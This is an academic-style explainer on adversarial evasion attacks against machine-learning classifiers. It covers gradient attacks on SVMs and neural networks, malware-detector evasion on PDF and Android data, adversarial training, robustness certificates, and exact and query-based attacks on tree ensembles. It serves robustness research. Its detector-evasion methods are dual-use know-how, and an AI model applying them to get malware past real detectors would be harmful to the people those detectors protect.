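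The density term also helps an attacker who works with a surrogate model. Far from any training data, a classifier's score depends largely on chance details of how it was fitted, so the surrogate and the target may disagree there. They are more likely to agree near legitimate data. However, the density term makes the attack's route less direct, so the attack may need more changes.

### Digits and PDF files

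Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the attack on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. When the attack left out the density term, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it hardly looked like one. When the term was included with a weight of λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

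The main test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files. Each of about 100 features counted how often a certain structural keyword occurred in the file. The attacker could only increase these counts, since removing content can corrupt the file. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold to block 0.5% of legitimate files and measured how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords.

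An attacker with full knowledge of the linear support vector machine almost always evaded it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The machine's gradient is constant, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, in most cases "/Linearized". The support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel was harder to evade. The neural network seemed much more robust than either, mostly because of a weakness in the attack. The factor g(x)(1 − g(x)) in the network's gradient is 0.25 at the boundary and only 0.001 where g(x) = 0.999. Where the gradient is this small, a step barely lowers the score, and for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps.

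With the density term at λ = 500, the attack evaded the network much more often. It also did better against the Gaussian kernel, but worse against the linear machine, where the direct route was already the best one. A simpler way to remove part of the flatness is to leave out the final sigmoid and run gradient descent on the sum inside it, which ranks inputs in the same order.

Keeping the target model secret gave little protection. When the attack omitted the density term, an attacker with a surrogate trained on 100 files labelled by the target succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, these were the first results to show that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded at test time, contrary to an earlier report.

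### Small changes to many pixels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that gives an image a chosen wrong label l. They approximated it by solving

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where the loss is small when the network assigns label l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They solved this for different values of c with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses past gradients to estimate how the function curves. A network's loss has many local minima, so the change found this way may be larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues measured it as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change at which each MNIST classifier got every training image wrong.

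| Classifier | Ordinary test error | Average change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The smaller network made less than a quarter as many errors as the weakly penalised linear classifier, yet slightly smaller changes to the input were enough to fool it. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is stronger than the changes that fooled both networks, but it caused no errors in either.

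Szegedy and colleagues suggested that evading inputs lie in tiny pockets that random noise rarely hits, although there is one near almost every image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that starts from linear classifiers. If an attacker shifts each of n features by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have average absolute size m, the score changes by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a shift of 0.1 per pixel, that is 3.9. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and with weights of equal size the score typically changes by only 0.14. The expression εmn is the L∞ formula again, since mn is the dual norm, the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of features even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

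Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the training loss for the correct label y, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each component. The method needs one gradient calculation instead of a long search. It finds the most damaging change within the budget for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability with a sigmoid.

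With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s. A linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits. A quarter of the pixel range is a large change, but nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white.

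Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε for one image and found that the network's class scores, before their conversion to probabilities, changed along nearly straight lines. The wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the study calculated where these pieces begin and end along lines through an input. Lines through the attacked image crossed many pieces, and those in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack crossed more than those in random directions. A network is therefore not exactly linear around an input, but its scores can still change fairly steadily if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. The argument that many small changes add up is exact for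 linear classifiers but probably only part of the explanation for networks.

### Training on attacked inputs

The fast gradient sign method needs little enough computation to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a loss that gave equal weight to each original image and an attacked copy of it with the correct label. They generated new copies throughout training so that the attacks fitted the current network. The error on attacked images was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained normally. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

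Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 17.9% is the error under the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so a stronger attack could raise it. The modern form of adversarial training is a min-max problem:

minimise over the model: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the worst attack on each example, which training programs usually approximate with several gradient steps. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) still count training against such attacks, together with variants that produce certificates, among the few defences that have proved effective. They also note that it takes much more computation than ordinary training and can force unfavourable trade-offs. The exact problem is difficult for kernel machines, so they solve an approximation. With two classes, the approximation is convex,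 so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With more classes it is not convex, and they use an iterative method that isn't guaranteed to find a global minimum. In their experiments, this training made kernel machines more robust than they already were.

### What makes a support vector machine harder to evade

Multiplying every weight and the constant b by ten leaves the minimal evasion distance unchanged, because g(x) and ‖w‖* both grow tenfold. A robust linear classifier therefore needs high scores relative to the size of its weights. Support vector machine training already favours something like this. It minimises a penalty on the size of w, called regularisation, plus the sum over the examples of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y g(x)). The hinge loss is zero only if an example is on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in absolute value.

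Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker. Let the attacker shift each training example xᵢ by some δᵢ, with a total budget c for all the shifts together. The robust training problem

minimise over w, b: max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

has the same solutions as the regularised one

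minimise over w, b: c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The proof compares the penalty with the largest increase in loss the attacker can cause. Shifting an example by δᵢ raises its loss by at most ‖w‖*‖δᵢ‖, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖*. If no flat boundary separates the training data perfectly, every linear classifier gets at least one example wrong. The loss on that example is already positive, so shifting it in the harmful direction raises the loss at the full rate. The attacker can use the whole budget on that example and raise the total loss by exactly c‖w‖*.

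This equivalence is easy to over-read, because it depends on several conditions:

- **The training data are not separable.** If they are, part of the attacker's budget may go into moving examples whose loss stays at zero. The penalty is then only an upper bound on the damage.
- **The budget covers all the examples together.** With c = 10 and 1,000 examples, the attacker can shift one example by 10, or all of them by 0.01 each. An evasion attacker has a separate budget for every input.
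- **With a kernel, the shifts take place in feature space.** A kernel machine is a linear classifier in a space of transformed inputs, and the theorem concerns shifts there. With a Gaussian kernel the transformed data are always separable, so only the upper bound holds.

The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect regularisation to help, but it does not guarantee that any particular input is safe. As expected, a stronger penalty made the linear classifiers tested by Szegedy and colleagues harder to fool, though it also made them less accurate.

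Goodfellow and colleagues analyzed logistic regression under L∞ when the attacker has a separate budget ε for each example, as in adversarial training. In this case, the term ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, appears inside each example's loss instead of as a separate penalty. It loses its effect once the model classifies an example confidently enough, while an ordinary weight penalty never does. On their maxout network, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a penalty on the first layer's absolute weights was already too strong at a coefficient of 0.0025, and training got stuck at more than 5% error.

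The dual norm also determines which penalty suits which attacker. The defender should keep the sum of the absolute weights small against an attacker who makes many tiny changes, measured by L∞. If the attacker's total change is limited in L1, the largest weight should be kept small so that no single feature has much influence. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter failed to do this, since a few of its weights were very large.

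*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applied evenly spread weights to Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin extracts strings from an app, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. Each string is a yes-or-no feature for a linear support vector machine. The hardened version, Sec-SVM, caps the absolute size of every weight. If an app scores 3.2 and the attacker can add harmless strings with weights of −2 and −1.5, adding those two is enough to evade detection. If no weight can exceed 0.5 in absolute size and the app's score stays the same, the attacker must add at least seven strings.

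Demontis and colleagues report that Sec-SVM was more secure than other classifiers, including some designed for security, and detected only slightly less malware when not under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes a reimplementation that also lost some detection performance, partly because of the defence itself and partly because its training converged less well. Limiting the weights increases the number of changes an attacker needs but does not make evasion impossible, so its usefulness depends on how many strings the attacker can add without breaking the app or leaving obvious traces. Demontis and colleagues left out apps that encrypt or thoroughly disguise their code, which defeat this kind of analysis.

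### Narrow kernels and hidden evading inputs

With a Gaussian kernel, the defender can also choose γ, which sets how quickly the influence of a training example fades. A larger γ makes the kernel narrower and less smooth. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found that this can make gradient attacks fail without reducing accuracy. They tested it on the handwritten-digit datasets MNIST and USPS and the e-mail dataset Spambase, counting an attack as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps. In every case, a small decrease in γ within a certain range caused a jump in the success rate.

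The jump also occurs in the invented classifier with examples at 0 and 4. From x = −1, both examples are to the right, so the malicious one pushes the attacker left while the legitimate one pulls right. Han and Rubinstein derive the γ at which the two influences balance, which is 0.067 here. At γ = 0.05 the legitimate example has the stronger influence, and descent goes right and crosses the boundary at 2.31. At γ = 1 descent goes left and fails. Han and Rubinstein explain such failures by comparing the gap between opposing examples with the kernel width, √(2/γ). Here the gap is 4, and the width is 6.3 at γ = 0.05 and 1.4 at γ = 1. When the gap is wider than the kernel, an attack can get trapped in the flat region between the classes.

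But the narrow kernel moves the boundary only slightly, increasing the minimal evasion distance from x = −1 by 5%, from 3.31 at γ = 0.05 to 3.49 at γ = 1. Evading inputs still exist, and an attacker who adds the density term finds them. Han and Rubinstein also designed a more effective attack for problems with several classes. Plain descent may lower the scores of the current class and its rival together, leaving their order unchanged, so the new attack follows the gradient of the ratio between the two scores instead. It cannot work with two classes, because the two scores are then opposites and their ratio is always −1.

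A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a narrow kernel is safe. Yadav and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, which need no gradient, to check for evading inputs that gradient attacks had missed because the scores were flat. They report that properly tuned support vector machines with Gaussian or Laplacian kernels are robust. The Laplacian kernel is similar to the Gaussian but has a sharper peak. Biggio and colleagues had proposed a different defence, drawing the boundary tightly around the legitimate data and treating everything outside it as suspicious. An attacker must then imitate legitimate inputs closely, which may be impossible for a file that has to contain working malicious code. Biggio and colleagues expected this defence to block more legitimate inputs too.

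### Certificates for kernel machines and networks

Certificates avoid the problem of failed attacks. One method uses the linearity of a kernel machine in feature space, where changing the label requires a change of at least g(x)/‖w‖, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector in that space. With a Gaussian kernel, an input change of L2 size d produces a feature-space change of √(2 − 2exp(−γd²)). If this is smaller than g(x)/‖w‖, the label cannot change.

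Szegedy and colleagues calculate a comparable bound for networks by multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer can enlarge a change in its input. In a fully connected layer, this factor is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A small enough product rules out evasion by small changes. For AlexNet, a deep image classifier, the factors they list for its eight weighted layers multiply to about 790,000, which is far too large to give a useful guarantee.

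Abstract interpretation, a method from program verification, follows the whole set of allowed inputs through the calculation. Ranzato and Zanella (2019) applied it to support vector machines in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*. Its simplest form represents each quantity as an interval. Suppose x may lie anywhere between −1.2 and −0.8 in the invented classifier with γ = 1. The first exponential is then between 0.24 and 0.53, and the second is practically zero. Adding 0.1 puts the score between 0.34 and 0.63. The score is always positive, so no input in this range evades the classifier.

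The table compares the two kinds of certificate for an attacker starting at x = −1.

| γ | Plain gradient descent | Largest change certified in feature space | Largest change certified with intervals | Minimal evasion distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Succeeds | 2.48 | 2.26 | 3.31 |
| 1 | Fails | 0.24 | 3.48 | 3.49 |

The narrow kernel would look very fragile if judged only by the feature-space certificate, and safe if judged only by gradient descent. Intervals come close to the true distance for the narrow kernel but fall well short for the wide one. They combine the lowest value of the first exponential with the highest value of the second, although these occur at opposite ends of the range of x. Ranzato and Zanella therefore also use affine forms, which express each quantity as a linear function of the input changes plus an error term. Affine forms preserve the dependence of both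 exponentials on the same x, so errors that would add up under intervals can partly cancel. If the lower bound on the score is still negative, the case remains undecided.

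## How can a tree ensemble be attacked when it has no gradient?

A tree ensemble has no gradient to follow, so an attacker can look for regions where the ensemble gives the other label and move the input into the nearest one.

For a single tree this takes little work, because the regions are the leaf boxes and the attacker can check all of them. To find the distance from x to a box, the attacker keeps each feature value that already lies in the box's interval for that feature and moves the others to the nearest end of their intervals. In the first tree of the card-payment example, a payment of 510 euros from an account 20 days old scores +2. The best attack must end in one of the two boxes with negative values. The box for payments up to 500 euros is 10 euros away, and the box for older accounts is 11 days away.

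Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, ran this exhaustive search on single trees for nine datasets. The search found smaller changes on every dataset than a black-box attack or an older heuristic did. On covtype, a forest-cover dataset, the average L∞ distance was 0.051 for the exhaustive search, 0.083 for the black-box attack and 0.254 for the heuristic, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1. An evaluator who relied on the heuristic would have thought the tree five times as robust as it was.

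### Why an ensemble is harder

An ensemble has far too many regions for this kind of search. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that evading an ensemble is NP-complete by reducing 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, to it.

A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses at once. Nobody knows a method that answers this quickly for every set of clauses. The proof turns m clauses into an ensemble of m trees:

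1. Each logical variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after another.
3. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path with a at most 0.5, b above 0.5 and c at most 0.5. The leaf at the end of this path has the value −m.
4. All other leaves have the value +1.

If an input satisfies every clause, each tree outputs +1 and the total is m, the number of clauses. If it violates a clause, the tree for that clause outputs −m and the others add at most m − 1, so the total is −1 or less. Anyone who could always find an input with a positive score whenever one exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

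The proof shows that finding any input with the other label, at any distance from the original, can be hard even when no tree has more than three levels. But the ensembles in the proof are built to be difficult, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles learned from data may be easier to evade in practice.

### The exact program

Their exact method translates the evasion problem into a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program all the conditions and the quantity to minimise are linear, and some variables must be whole numbers. Three invented stumps are enough to show how it works:

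- The first outputs −2 if x₁ is below 0.5, and +1 otherwise.
- The second outputs −1 if x₂ is below 0.4, and +2 otherwise.
- The third outputs −0.5 if x₁ is below 0.6, and +1 otherwise.

Together they divide the plane into six regions with these totals:

| | x₂ below 0.4 | x₂ at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁ at least 0.5 but below 0.6 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| x₁ at least 0.6 | +1 | +4 |

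The input (0.45, 0.32) scores −3.5, and the attacker wants a positive score. Raising x₁ to 0.6 achieves this by changing only one feature. Moving to (0.5, 0.4) changes both features, but by smaller amounts.

| Distance | Move to (0.6, 0.32) | Move to (0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| L2 | 0.15 | 0.094 |
| L∞ | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The program represents an input by the tests it passes rather than by its feature values. Each test has a **predicate variable**, which is 1 if the test is true and 0 otherwise. Let p₁ stand for "x₁ is below 0.5", p₂ for "x₁ is below 0.6" and p₃ for "x₂ is below 0.4". A number below 0.5 is also below 0.6, so the program includes the consistency constraint p₁ ≤ p₂. Features with more thresholds have a longer chain of these inequalities. Trees that contain the same test share its variable.

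Each leaf gets a **leaf variable**, which is 1 if the input ends there. In every tree the leaf variables must add up to 1. Further constraints tie them to the predicates. At a tree's root, the leaf variables on the "true" side must add up to p, and those on the "false" side to 1 − p. Lower down, the input may never reach a given test, so equality would be too strict. There the constraint is

(sum of leaf variables on the true side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of leaf variables on the false side)

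These constraints force every leaf variable to be 0 or 1 once the predicate variables are integers. The solver can therefore treat the leaf variables as continuous, which leaves fewer integer variables to search over.

The mislabel constraint requires the total of the active leaf values to reach zero. For a stump, one leaf variable equals p and the other equals 1 − p, so the total for the three stumps simplifies to

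4 − 3p₁ − 1.5p₂ − 3p₃ ≥ 0

The objective has to express distance through the same predicates. The best position for x₁ in any region is its original value or the end of the interval nearest to it. It therefore moves by 0 if p₁ and p₂ are both 1, by 0.05 if only p₂ is 1, and by 0.15 if both are 0. The expression 0.15 − 0.05p₁ − 0.10p₂ gives all three values. For x₂ the expression is 0.08 − 0.08p₃, and the L1 problem is to

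minimise 0.23 − 0.05p₁ − 0.10p₂ − 0.08p₃

The solution is p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1, p₃ = 0, which gives the point (0.5, 0.4) at distance 0.13. The other distances need only a different objective. For L0, the program minimises 2 − p₁ − p₃, and for L2 it minimises the sum of squared movements. For L∞, it minimises a new variable b, subject to no feature moving by more than b.

A solver for such a program first lets the predicates take fractional values. Here the fractional solution with the smallest L1 distance is p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1, p₃ = 5/6, at a distance of 0.063. No input corresponds to this solution, but it proves that no evading input is closer than 0.063. The solver then considers p₃ = 0 and p₃ = 1 separately, and keeps splitting cases and discarding those that cannot contain a closer evading input than the best found so far. When it finishes, it has the minimal evasion distance, which also certifies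 that no smaller change to the original input can evade the ensemble.

Kantchelian and colleagues' program can include rules about which inputs are possible. For example, if exactly one of K yes-or-no features must be 1, then exactly K − 1 of the predicates "xᵢ is below 0.5" must be true. The attacker can also give each feature its own weight under L0. A test such as "x is below 0.5" has no largest value that passes it, so when a feature has to move down across a threshold, the program places it 0.0001 below.

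The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) reports solving times for boosted trees under L∞. One input took 0.013 seconds with an ensemble of four trees, and 52 minutes with 300 trees trained on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. The time also depends on the distance used, averaging 375 seconds per MNIST image under L∞ but 32.5 seconds under L2.

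### Changing one feature at a time

For L0, Kantchelian and colleagues also give a faster method that does not guarantee the smallest change. At each step, it changes the one feature that raises the score most, until the label flips. For the three stumps, it moves x₁ to 0.6 and stops after one step.

A direct implementation would be slow. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 contains up to 15,000 tests, and the threshold in each test is another value to try. Trying each value means running all 1,000 trees, with four comparisons per tree, so one step could take 60 million comparisons.

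*Symbolic prediction* avoids most of this work by going through each tree only once. Instead of a fixed input, it sends down the tree an input in which one feature, not yet chosen, may change. At each test it follows both branches if a change to one feature could lead to either. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require a second feature to change. At each leaf that it reaches through a change, it notes the feature, the interval of values that leads there, and the effect on the tree's output. For the three stumps the notes are:

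| Stump | Feature and new value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| First | x₁ at least 0.5 | +3 |
| Second | x₂ at least 0.4 | +3 |
| Third | x₁ at least 0.6 | +1.5 |

The method then adds up the effects for each feature and interval. Moving x₁ to between 0.5 and 0.6 raises the score by 3, and moving it to 0.6 or above raises it by 4.5, the largest increase available. The running time is proportional to |f| log |f|, where |f| is the total number of tests, while the direct method's is roughly proportional to |f| times the number of trees and increases with tree depth. Kantchelian and colleagues needed the faster method to generate more than 11 million altered inputs for training.

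The method's weakness is that it evaluates only one change at a time. Suppose an input scores −4.5 and needs a score above zero to change class. One tree adds 10 if features A and B both change, and five stumps each add 1 if a different further feature changes. Changing A or B alone gives no gain, so the method changes the other five features, although changing A and B would have been enough.

### Moving from leaf to leaf

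Zhang and colleagues' *leaf-tuple attack* represents an input as a tuple of the leaves it reaches, one per tree. The attack starts from an input that already has the wrong label and tries to bring it closer to the original. In each round, it considers the tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf, keeps those that still have the wrong label, and moves to the one whose region is nearest to the original input. One step can change several features because a path down a tree can test several.

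In the three-stump example with L1 distance, suppose the attack starts at (0.9, 0.9). The nearest point to (0.45, 0.32) in the region containing that starting point is (0.6, 0.4), at distance 0.23. The third stump's box prevents x₁ from moving closer, and the second stump's box prevents x₂ from moving closer. The first stump's box blocks neither move, so exchanging its leaf cannot help. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general, and their attack tries new leaves only in trees whose boxes prevent the current point from moving closer. Exchanging the third stump's leaf leads to (0.5, 0.4), at distance 0.13, while exchanging the second's leads to (0.6, 0.32), at distance 0.15. The attack picks (0.5, 0.4), which is the best possible result.

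A different starting point can give a worse result. Starting from (0.9, 0.1), the nearest point to the original input in that region is (0.6, 0.32). Raising x₂ to 0.4 alone would increase the distance, and lowering x₁ below 0.6 alone would restore the original label. Reaching (0.5, 0.4) requires both changes at once, so the basic attack gets stuck at a distance of 0.15. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 20 random starting points and randomly perturb the final result in case it can still improve.

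An experiment on MNIST compared three ways of searching for an adversarial example close to the original input, using L2 distance and no random perturbations. Changing one feature at a time reached an average distance of 0.229 in 0.069 seconds. The leaf-tuple attack, which exchanges whole leaves, reached 0.108 in 0.105 seconds. Trying every leaf of every tree, and moving the input as far as necessary to reach it, gave 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds.

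For an ensemble, the *region-based attack* by Yang and colleagues takes the training examples nearest to x that have a different label, finds the region around each, and moves x to the closest point in any of these regions. They used 100 examples for random forests. They claim that the result always evades the classifier, but this assumes that the forest labels those training examples correctly, so an attacker should check that it does. On random forests, the attack found smaller changes than a black-box attack on five of nine datasets.

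The table compares these attacks on boosted trees under L∞, along with three that need no knowledge of the trees. SignOPT and HopSkipJump use only predicted labels and try to follow the decision boundary towards the original input. Cube, by Andriushchenko and Hein, sets a few random features to the edge of the allowed range and keeps the change if it moves the score towards misclassification.

| Attack | MNIST: distance | MNIST: time | HIGGS: distance | HIGGS: time |
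|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | 0.195 | 3.7 s | 0.009 | 0.47 s |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 28.7 s | 0.012 | 0.16 s |
| Region-based | 0.983 | 4.1 s | 0.099 | 55 s |
| Cube | 0.056 | 4.4 s | 0.005 | 0.86 s |
| Leaf-tuple | 0.029 | 0.24 s | 0.004 | 0.04 s |
| Exact program | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.004 | 52 min |

HopSkipJump's running time varied, and Zhang and colleagues also report a time of 1.8 seconds for it on MNIST. They ran the exact program on only 50 inputs for these two datasets, compared with 500 for most of the other attacks.

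The region-based attack does badly on MNIST because the nearest image of another digit differs in many pixels, so its region is far away. Yang and colleagues had first reduced their images to 25 features. The method is quick and fairly accurate on small problems. With ten features and four trees, it took less than a millisecond and found distances 11% above the minimum.

SignOPT and HopSkipJump can get stuck because the ensemble's decision boundary consists of flat walls meeting at right angles. A closer adversarial example may lie just around a corner, but these attacks stop because following the wall towards it would first increase the distance from the original input. They also need between 100 and 632 predictions from the whole ensemble in each round. On MNIST, a round of the leaf-tuple attack compares about 368 tuples, but each differs from the current one in a single leaf, so the attack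 can update the previous total instead of running all the trees again.

Even the leaf-tuple attack found adversarial examples at twice the minimal distance on MNIST, though on random forests its distances were never more than 17% above the minimum under L∞. An evaluator who uses it alone may therefore overestimate robustness, especially for boosted trees on images.

### Attacking many inputs in a row

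To estimate an ensemble's robust accuracy, an evaluator may have to attack thousands of inputs. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that evading inputs for a given ensemble tend to differ from the originals in the same few features. They generated 10,000 evading inputs each for MNIST and webspam, a dataset of spam web pages. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evading inputs.

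One method first attacks a few hundred inputs and records which features change. It then holds all the other features fixed, which makes parts of the trees unreachable. For example, if the attacker cannot change a person's age and the person is 55, every test of age has a known result, and the attacker can delete the branches that a 55-year-old never reaches. This leaves a smaller ensemble that is easier to search. An input that evades the pruned ensemble also evades the full one, because the fixed features send it down the same branches in both.

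A failed search of the pruned ensemble doesn't rule out an attack, since the attack may need to change one of the fixed features. Cascioli and colleagues therefore tested a mixed mode that limits the pruned search to a second or less and runs the full search if the pruned one fails. They paired both modes with the exact program and with Veritas, a faster program that combines compatible leaves using a heuristic. Veritas searches for the most confident error within a fixed distance rather than the smallest change.

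Pruning alone made the searches 7.7 times faster on average and 35.9 times faster at best. It kept 19% of the features on average and missed 6.4% of the evading inputs that the full search found. The mixed mode misses none of them, but its speedup ranged from none to about sevenfold. Pruning alone is good enough for generating a few thousand altered inputs for training, but the mixed mode is the better choice for measuring robust accuracy, because every miss makes the ensemble look more robust than it is.

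Running times from different studies are hard to compare. In Cascioli and colleagues' experiments, the exact program handled 10,000 MNIST images in 20 minutes with boosted trees, far faster than Zhang and colleagues' 375 seconds per image. But Cascioli and colleagues used a task with two classes instead of ten, and their search had a distance limit. The two studies also got different results on which kind of ensemble is harder to search. Zhang and colleagues' exact program was much faster on large random forests than on large boosted ensembles, whereas Cascioli and colleagues' runs on forests hit a six-hour limit on six of ten datasets. The two groups trained and tuned their ensembles differently, so neither result describes forests in general.

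### Attacks through queries

All the tree-specific attacks above require access to the trees. An attacker without it can train a surrogate, but Yang and colleagues report that inputs made to evade models with gradients often fail against trees. The attacker can instead query the target directly.

If the target returns scores, the attacker can try to estimate a gradient. ZOO, an attack developed for neural networks, changes one feature at a time by a small step h and measures the effect on the loss J for the correct label y:

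slope for feature j ≈ [J(x + h eⱼ, y) − J(x, y)] / h

where eⱼ is a change of 1 in feature j alone. This works on a smooth model. On trees, the result depends on whether the step happens to cross a threshold. Applied to the score of the three stumps at (0.45, 0.32), the same formula gives these estimates:

| Step h | Estimated slope for x₁ | Estimated slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
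| 0.06 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 30 |

With the smallest step, the attacker learns nothing, although an evading input lies only 0.08 away under L∞. Random search avoids this problem. Square Attack shifts randomly chosen groups of features to the edge of the allowed range and keeps a shift if it increases the loss. With a budget of 0.1, shifting both features up gives (0.55, 0.42), which evades the stumps. If the attacker chooses both directions at random, one attempt in four succeeds.

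Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how much this matters by attacking random forests and XGBoost, a popular implementation of gradient boosting, on one phishing dataset and three network-traffic datasets. Their robustness index is the average accuracy under attack as the L∞ budget rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. A higher index means the classifier looks more robust.

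| Dataset | XGBoost: ZOO | XGBoost: HopSkipJump | XGBoost: Square | Forest: ZOO | Forest: HopSkipJump | Forest: Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

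On the phishing data, ZOO did almost no damage to XGBoost, which was 98.1% accurate without an attack. The forest was more robust than XGBoost under Square Attack, but an evaluator who ran only ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was nearly invulnerable and more robust than the forest.

Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the failure to the trees' flat leaves, where the estimated slopes are close to zero and their signs are effectively random. Their SHAP measurements fit this explanation. SHAP values divide a prediction among the features and, for trees, change only when an input crosses a threshold. ZOO's altered inputs shifted these values considerably, so the inputs were crossing thresholds, but in directions that did little to change the label.

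ZOO was more effective against the forests than against the XGBoost models. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging, which they say makes the forests' boundary smoother. But a forest's score is also constant between thresholds, so a small step changes it only by crossing one. Their forests had deeper trees than their XGBoost models, with up to 12 levels compared with 6 on the phishing data, and so probably had more thresholds to cross. The experiments do not separate the effect of averaging from that of tree depth.

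The table comes from single runs, but Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison between ZOO and Square Attack with five random seeds. On the phishing data, the gap for XGBoost averaged 0.575, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The averages on the other datasets were between 0.534 and 0.541, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The forests' ZOO index on UNSW-NB15 is less certain, because the paper gives it as 0.806 in its main results and 0.949 in its discussion.

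The attacks also had different query budgets. With 48 features, ZOO made 20 × 49 = 980 queries for each budget value, while Square Attack made 150, so a shortage of queries cannot explain why ZOO did worse. It may explain part of HopSkipJump's weakness, because HopSkipJump used only 20 samples per round to estimate a direction. Rajhans and Khawarev also tested HopSkipJump on 120 inputs instead of 300.

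They also gave ZOO more queries. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 whether the attack probed 12% of the features or all of them, and at 0.920 whether it took 20 steps or 200. They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to flat prediction surfaces. But neither test varied the finite-difference step h, and the stumps show that a larger h can make a useless estimate useful. The experiments establish that more queries of the same kind do not help on this dataset, but not that every finite-difference attack on trees must fail.

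Newer black-box attacks are designed for tabular data instead of images. For example, *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents an attack for datasets that mix numerical and other features. The attack needs only the labels the target model predicts.

Rajhans and Khawarev recommend Square Attack as the main test for tree ensembles. That is reasonable for estimating what an outsider could do through queries, but an evaluator who has the model can do better with attacks that use the structure of the trees. Rajhans and Khawarev tested none of these. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiment, one such attack, the leaf-tuple attack, needed about half as much change to the input as Cube and took about a twentieth of the time.

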